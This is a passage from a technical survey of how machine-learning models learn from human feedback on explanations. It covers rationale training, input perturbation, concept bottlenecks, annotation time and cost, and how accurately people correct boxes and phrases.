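Training on people's marks more than doubled the model's agreement with them but didn't improve its answers. The marks did contain useful information, since an ordinary classifier reached 74% when it saw only the marked text. But the model couldn't reproduce the marks well enough to benefit. Randomly deleting about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced it much less.

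Carton and colleagues therefore penalised missed evidence more heavily, selected whole sentences, and labelled text as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant part. The last row combines these changes and shows the best of 72 versions, which makes the result look better than it is. But each change also improved MultiRC accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average across the versions.

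About a quarter of the human rationales led the classifier to a wrong answer when it saw only the rationale, so the researchers tried training only on the others. Accuracy barely changed on MultiRC and fell by about one point on two other datasets, possibly because less training data remained.

### Changing the input instead of the explanation

One response to unfaithful explanations is to leave them out of the training objective. The user still marks what to ignore, but training then requires the right answer even when the marked region changes. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* minimises

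loss on the original image + α × (largest loss when each marked pixel changes by at most κ)

In the earlier example with a patch of strength 2, a gradient penalty is zero because a slight change to the patch does not affect the score. If κ is 2, this objective also covers the photograph without the patch. The score falls to 0 there, so training penalises the shortcut. In practice, a search program is used to find the most harmful change, and it may miss it.

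The paper compared the methods on the skin images. The last column is the average of the two groups without patches, since no malignant images have patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Changed inputs | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
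| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The gradient penalty made the classifier better at recognising benign lesions without patches but much worse at detecting cancer. Its average across those two groups fell, so it seems mainly to have called more lesions benign rather than become better at telling them apart. Combining the penalty with changed inputs raised the average by only about two points, and the classifier still missed more cancers than before.

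Changing inputs works less well when the shortcut covers many pixels. The paper illustrates this with a simple model that has one noisy relevant feature and D irrelevant features, each of which matches the answer perfectly in training. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K ÷ (K + D), where K measures how precise that feature is. With K = 10, the weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.10 with 90. In a test where the shortcut filled half of each picture, the gradient penalty alone reached 72.5% and changing inputs alone reached 67.6%, but combining them reached 96.9%.

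### Computing the answer from the explanation

Another response is to build a model that uses its explanation to compute the answer, as a concept bottleneck model does. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes the equivalent for text, in which one part of the model produces an explanation and another predicts the answer from that explanation alone. Correcting the explanation then changes the second part's input.

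The part that chooses the evidence still reads the whole input, so it can use a shortcut to reach an answer and then select evidence that suits it. If it is trained together with the part that answers, its choice of words can also signal the answer. Human marks can have the same problem. In e-SNLI, the instructions for marking words depended on the label, and a classifier trained to read the marked words scored nearly 100%. Carton and colleagues suspect that the pattern of marks gave away the label. Their own best model on MultiRC could also read the unmarked text, so the evidence it selected may not have determined its answer.

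For some problems, a model can write a program for a computer to run, so the answer follows from the written steps. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program.

### Checks that would show a real change

The most direct check is to change only the suspected cause, as Nauta and colleagues did when they pasted patches into malignant images. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the errors, whatever reason the model might have given.

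Small differences between two sets of 30 responses can easily be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. They also tried to predict the results without running the experiments. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did no better than reading the conversation alone, so these tools cannot yet replace testing the model.

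To evaluate feedback on explanations, developers can run the same test before and after training:

1. Change the cue in new inputs that nobody has corrected, and count how many answers change. If removing the patch changes 40 diagnoses in 100 before training and 38 afterwards, the classifier still uses the patch, however good its highlight looks.
2. Repeat the training with random feedback. If the count falls just as far, the user's corrections did not cause the improvement.
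3. Report accuracy on the training data and on ordinary test data, as well as on data where the shortcut fails. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy because a large drop there can reveal that the method merely disrupted what the model had learned.
4. For written reasoning, change a step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, check whether the model wrote that it had found the error.

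Developers should also test explanations on cues they did not plant. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method meant to make models' explanations more faithful. It gained 35 points in tests with planted hints, but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

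## What does each type cost, and how well do people give it?

Accepting or rejecting something already on the screen takes a few seconds. Writing a comment takes several minutes, and marking all the evidence in a document can take half an hour. People correct obvious faults fairly well but often miss a shortcut they haven't been told about.

### Time and expertise

Marking reasons takes less extra time than it might seem, because anyone who labels a text has to read it and find some reasons anyway. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people as they labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative, and as they labelled 50 others while also highlighting phrases that supported the label. For the same amount of text, labelling and highlighting together took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as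 labelling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. They marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average.

The instructions also affect the time and cost. Zaidan and colleagues told people not to go out of their way to mark everything. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, needed all the evidence marked in some of its test documents, which took five minutes for a film review. Crowdworkers took 21 minutes for each document that came with a yes/no question. The researchers hadn't expected it to take that long, and their payment of $1.50 per document came to only about $4.30 an hour. Medical professionals took 31 minutes per document and cost $13 each time, or about $25 an hour.

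Boxes and reasoning steps are quicker to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed 90 photographs in which boxes marked the faces a program had supposedly found. The session took about 11 minutes, or roughly seven seconds per photograph. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), students looked for the wrong step in short mathematics solutions, which took about a minute per solution.

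| Response | Material | Time | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a word | News stories and online posts | 2.8 s | No experience of the material | Raghavan and colleagues |
| Label a document | News stories and online posts | 14.3 s | No experience of the material | Raghavan and colleagues |
| Check a box and, in some groups, redraw it | Photographs of faces | About 7 s | Crowdworkers | Honeycutt and colleagues |
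| Delete bad concepts from a list of ten | Image classifiers | 34 s per list | Machine-learning practitioners and researchers | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Label a review | Film reviews | 28–104 s | Two students and two of the researchers | Zaidan and colleagues |
| Mark a phrase as evidence | Film reviews | 10–20 s, including reading | Two students and two of the researchers | Zaidan and colleagues |
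| Find the wrong step | Solutions of four to seven steps | 58–65 s | University students | Zhou and colleagues |
| Mark all the evidence | Film reviews | 5 min | Fluent English speakers | *ERASER* |
| Mark all the evidence | Documents with a yes/no question | 21 min | Experienced crowdworkers | *ERASER* |
| Mark all the evidence | Medical documents | 31 min | Medical professionals | *ERASER* |
| Comment on a rationale | Reading and medical questions | 6–8 min | Health care workers for the medical questions | Malaviya and colleagues |

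The times do not show which type of feedback is fastest to give, because the tasks, tools and people differ. Even among Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, who all labelled film reviews, the slowest took almost four times as long per review as the fastest. Many experiments on highlights used computer-generated masks or existing outlines, so they provide no times for drawing highlights.

Asking people to choose a label and mark the evidence for it in one task costs less than collecting the two separately, but may make the marks less consistent. *ER-Test* (2022) paid crowdworkers $0.25 per item for a label, $0.30 for marked evidence and $0.35 for both, based on rough estimates of how long each task would take. The overlap between different people's marks was 0.78 when they only marked evidence and 0.66 when they also chose the label. Part of this difference may be because people who chose different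 labels had to mark different evidence.

### Gain for the time spent

Rationales are worth collecting only if they help more than spending the same time on labels. With the largest training set, Zaidan and colleagues' rationales raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. But all the rationales came from one researcher whose speed the paper does not report, so the gain per minute is unknown. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time for most people, so a fair comparison would be a classifier trained on labels alone for about twice as many reviews.

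A few studies measured both time and improvement. Ratner and colleagues' results work out to a gain of about 12 F1 points per hour spent writing labelling rules and three per hour of labelling by crowdworkers. The figure for rules excludes the time spent on the rest of the day's training.

In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, participants spent 34 seconds deleting concepts and raised the model's accuracy on the affected class by 9.9 points. They could not have kept improving it at that rate, because each list contained only a few concepts worth deleting.

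Comments on single answers take far more time. Malaviya and colleagues' figures imply 16 to 27 minutes of writing per corrected answer on reading questions and 29 to 92 minutes on medical ones, depending on the format of the rationale. This is partly because the questions were unusually hard for the model, and partly because each comment could fix only one answer.

### How accurately people correct boxes and phrases

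Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 713 people to check the explanations of an image classifier that, unknown to them, did not exist. Each heavily blurred photograph showed a face, with a box drawn on it that supposedly marked what the classifier had used. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The researchers measured what share of the correct area the final box covered.

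| Photographs | First experiment | Second experiment, final session |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hard | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Box correct at first | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Box wrong at first | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally good, and it improved the boxes overall. In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes started out perfect, eight covered a quarter of the correct area and eight missed it completely, for an average coverage of 0.65. Participants raised that average to about 0.76.

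But people also moved boxes that were already right, which matters more as a model gets better. If 90% of the boxes had been perfect and people had made errors at the same rates, their feedback would have lowered the average coverage from 0.91 to 0.79. Feedback would lower coverage once more than about 74% of the boxes were perfect. Clearer photographs and more time would probably raise that threshold. Asking a second person to confirm each change would also help, but it would take more work.

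The study mainly tested whether the order of a model's mistakes affects the feedback. In the first experiment, the mistakes came mostly early, came mostly late or were spread evenly. People who saw most of them early were slightly less inclined to leave a wrong box in place on hard photographs. Their final boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants did two sessions with a pretend update between them. The quality of the first session's boxes had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second, and changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points on either kind of box.

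People disagree more about which words are evidence than about where a face is. All four of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 89% of the reviews. But when two annotators agreed on the label, only 40–80% of the phrases one had marked overlapped with anything the other had marked. The same words can even support opposite labels. One annotator counted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another marked part of it as criticism.

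Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Developers often give people the correct label and ask them to justify it, which can hide such disagreement. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) had people justify labels they had chosen themselves, because explaining someone else's choice is error-prone and a supplied label may match some groups' intuitions better than others'.

### Noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned

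Pesenti and colleagues' participants knew that the box should surround a face, but someone looking for a shortcut may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted in the training photographs. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

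The table gives the median rating of the faulty classifiers. Concept scores show how much named concepts affect a classifier's answer, and influential images are the training photographs that affected that answer most.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlight | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifiers. People who saw influential images rated both faulty and sound classifiers a 3, so they had not told the two apart. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty classifiers.

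Adebayo and colleagues also found that highlights can raise false alarms. When they added a hospital tag to X-rays, several highlighting methods marked the tag even for a model that did not rely on it. A user could spend time erasing that shading without changing any of the model's answers. The methods also did poorly at revealing a blurred background, even when the model did rely on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. But it scores the methods by computation, so a good score would not show that people notice the shortcut. Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their participants improved classifiers without being told what the shortcut was. It is easy to spot that "cat" doesn't belong in a list of concept names for the class "keyboard", but such a list helps only if it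 includes the shortcut.

People also need explanations that are accurate enough to learn from. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, based on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A highlight showed roughly where to look, and the researchers varied how much it overlapped the true stretch. After 20 practice curves with the AI's answers, participants predicted its answers for 20 more.

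| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but the drop from 85% to 70% overlap lowered it significantly. At 70% or below, no participant correctly predicted more than three quarters of the answers. With a perfect highlight, some people did very well while others stayed near chance, and most could not say what the AI was using. This is a particular problem for comments and rules, because a user who misunderstands the model may object to something it does not use.

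### Effects on the person giving feedback

Giving feedback might also change what people think of a system. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this with systems that never changed and were right 80% of the time. In their first experiment, with 107 people, one group only said whether the program had found the faces correctly, while the other also corrected the boxes marking the faces. Some people in each group believed the program was learning from them, but this belief had no significant effect.

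The paper's abstract states that correcting the boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the paper counts neither effect as significant (the p-value for perceived accuracy was 0.050). The one significant difference between the groups was that people who corrected boxes were more likely to think the program had changed for the worse, and this effect was small.

The second and third experiments, with 144 crowdworkers and 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the program's choice of subject, and others also edited its list of the five most important words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on how much people trusted the program, how accurate they thought it was, or how relevant they found the words.

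Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box feels like fixing an obvious error, while choosing words feels like sharing an opinion. The experiments also differ in material and length, so they cannot confirm this explanation. People in all the text groups thought the program had become more accurate over time, while people in the photograph groups thought it had become less accurate. Users' impressions therefore don't reliably show whether their feedback has changed a model.

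Explanations can also make people more likely to agree with the model. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested this with 36 crowdworkers, who judged from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000. One group saw only the record, another also saw the model's guess, and the third also saw a bar chart of the features behind the guess. Compared with seeing the guess alone, seeing the chart as well helped people who had done well during practice give better labels, but it made those who had done badly more likely to accept the model's wrong guesses. Each group had only 12 people, so this result is tentative.

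Only people who knew something about AI reported a higher workload with the chart than with plain labelling, perhaps because they examined it more carefully. The chart also led people to trust an early, poor version of the model less and a later, better one more. It made no significant difference to the model's accuracy after 20 labels.

The model learned only from the labels, but the researchers also invited people to comment on the chart. They received 258 comments over 480 trials, and about 45% contained too little information to use. In most of the useful ones, people asked for a feature to count more or less, such as "Too much weight put into being married". The chart showed five features, but people typically commented on only one, so a program should not treat the other four as approved.

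### Helping people to give better feedback

Letting people edit a first draft can save time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), pre-filled annotations reduced the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds. But some of the saving could come from people accepting a draft they would otherwise have questioned, as the weaker crowdworkers did with the model's guesses about income.

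Highlighting evidence can make checking faster and more accurate. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), people judged whether a system had answered questions about a passage correctly. The median time for five questions was 322 seconds without a highlight. Highlighting the evidence saved 21 seconds and raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 27%. Adding clarifying notes to the highlight saved 36 seconds and raised the odds by about 17%.

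The layout of written reasoning can matter more. Zhou and colleagues gave 125 students ten solutions each, and each student saw all ten in the same one of four displays. Three of the displays were interactive, and these placed a summary of the problem beside the solution and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared.

| Display | Wrong step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
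| Plain text | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simple code | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text for finding the wrong step. Time did not differ significantly between displays. If the percentages cover all nine faulty solutions in each set, the students spent about 109 seconds per correctly located error with plain text and 76 seconds with the diagram. The interactive displays shared several features, so the diagram itself may account for only part of its advantage.

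The paper prints the same overall test statistic for three different outcomes, which is probably a mistake for at least two of them. Students correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong in 73.5–85.6% of cases, but nine in ten solutions contained an error, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. How often students found the step with the error is therefore the better measure.

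Another approach is to tell people what the learner is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with a robot arm learning to carry a mug. Twelve people guided the arm by hand under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without further guidance, first showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop.

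Naming the feature improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalised scale, whereas it got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour. But the learning program gave extra weight to the named feature only in the naming condition. When the researchers applied that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the extra weight, demonstrations given after the feature was named also made the reward function worse, by 0.017.

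Most people given the explanation reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. The explanation did not significantly change people's workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Much of the measured benefit came from the program having information on what each demonstration was about. A system that asks a dermatologist about a coloured patch should therefore store the question with the answer, so that training can apply the correction only to that patch.
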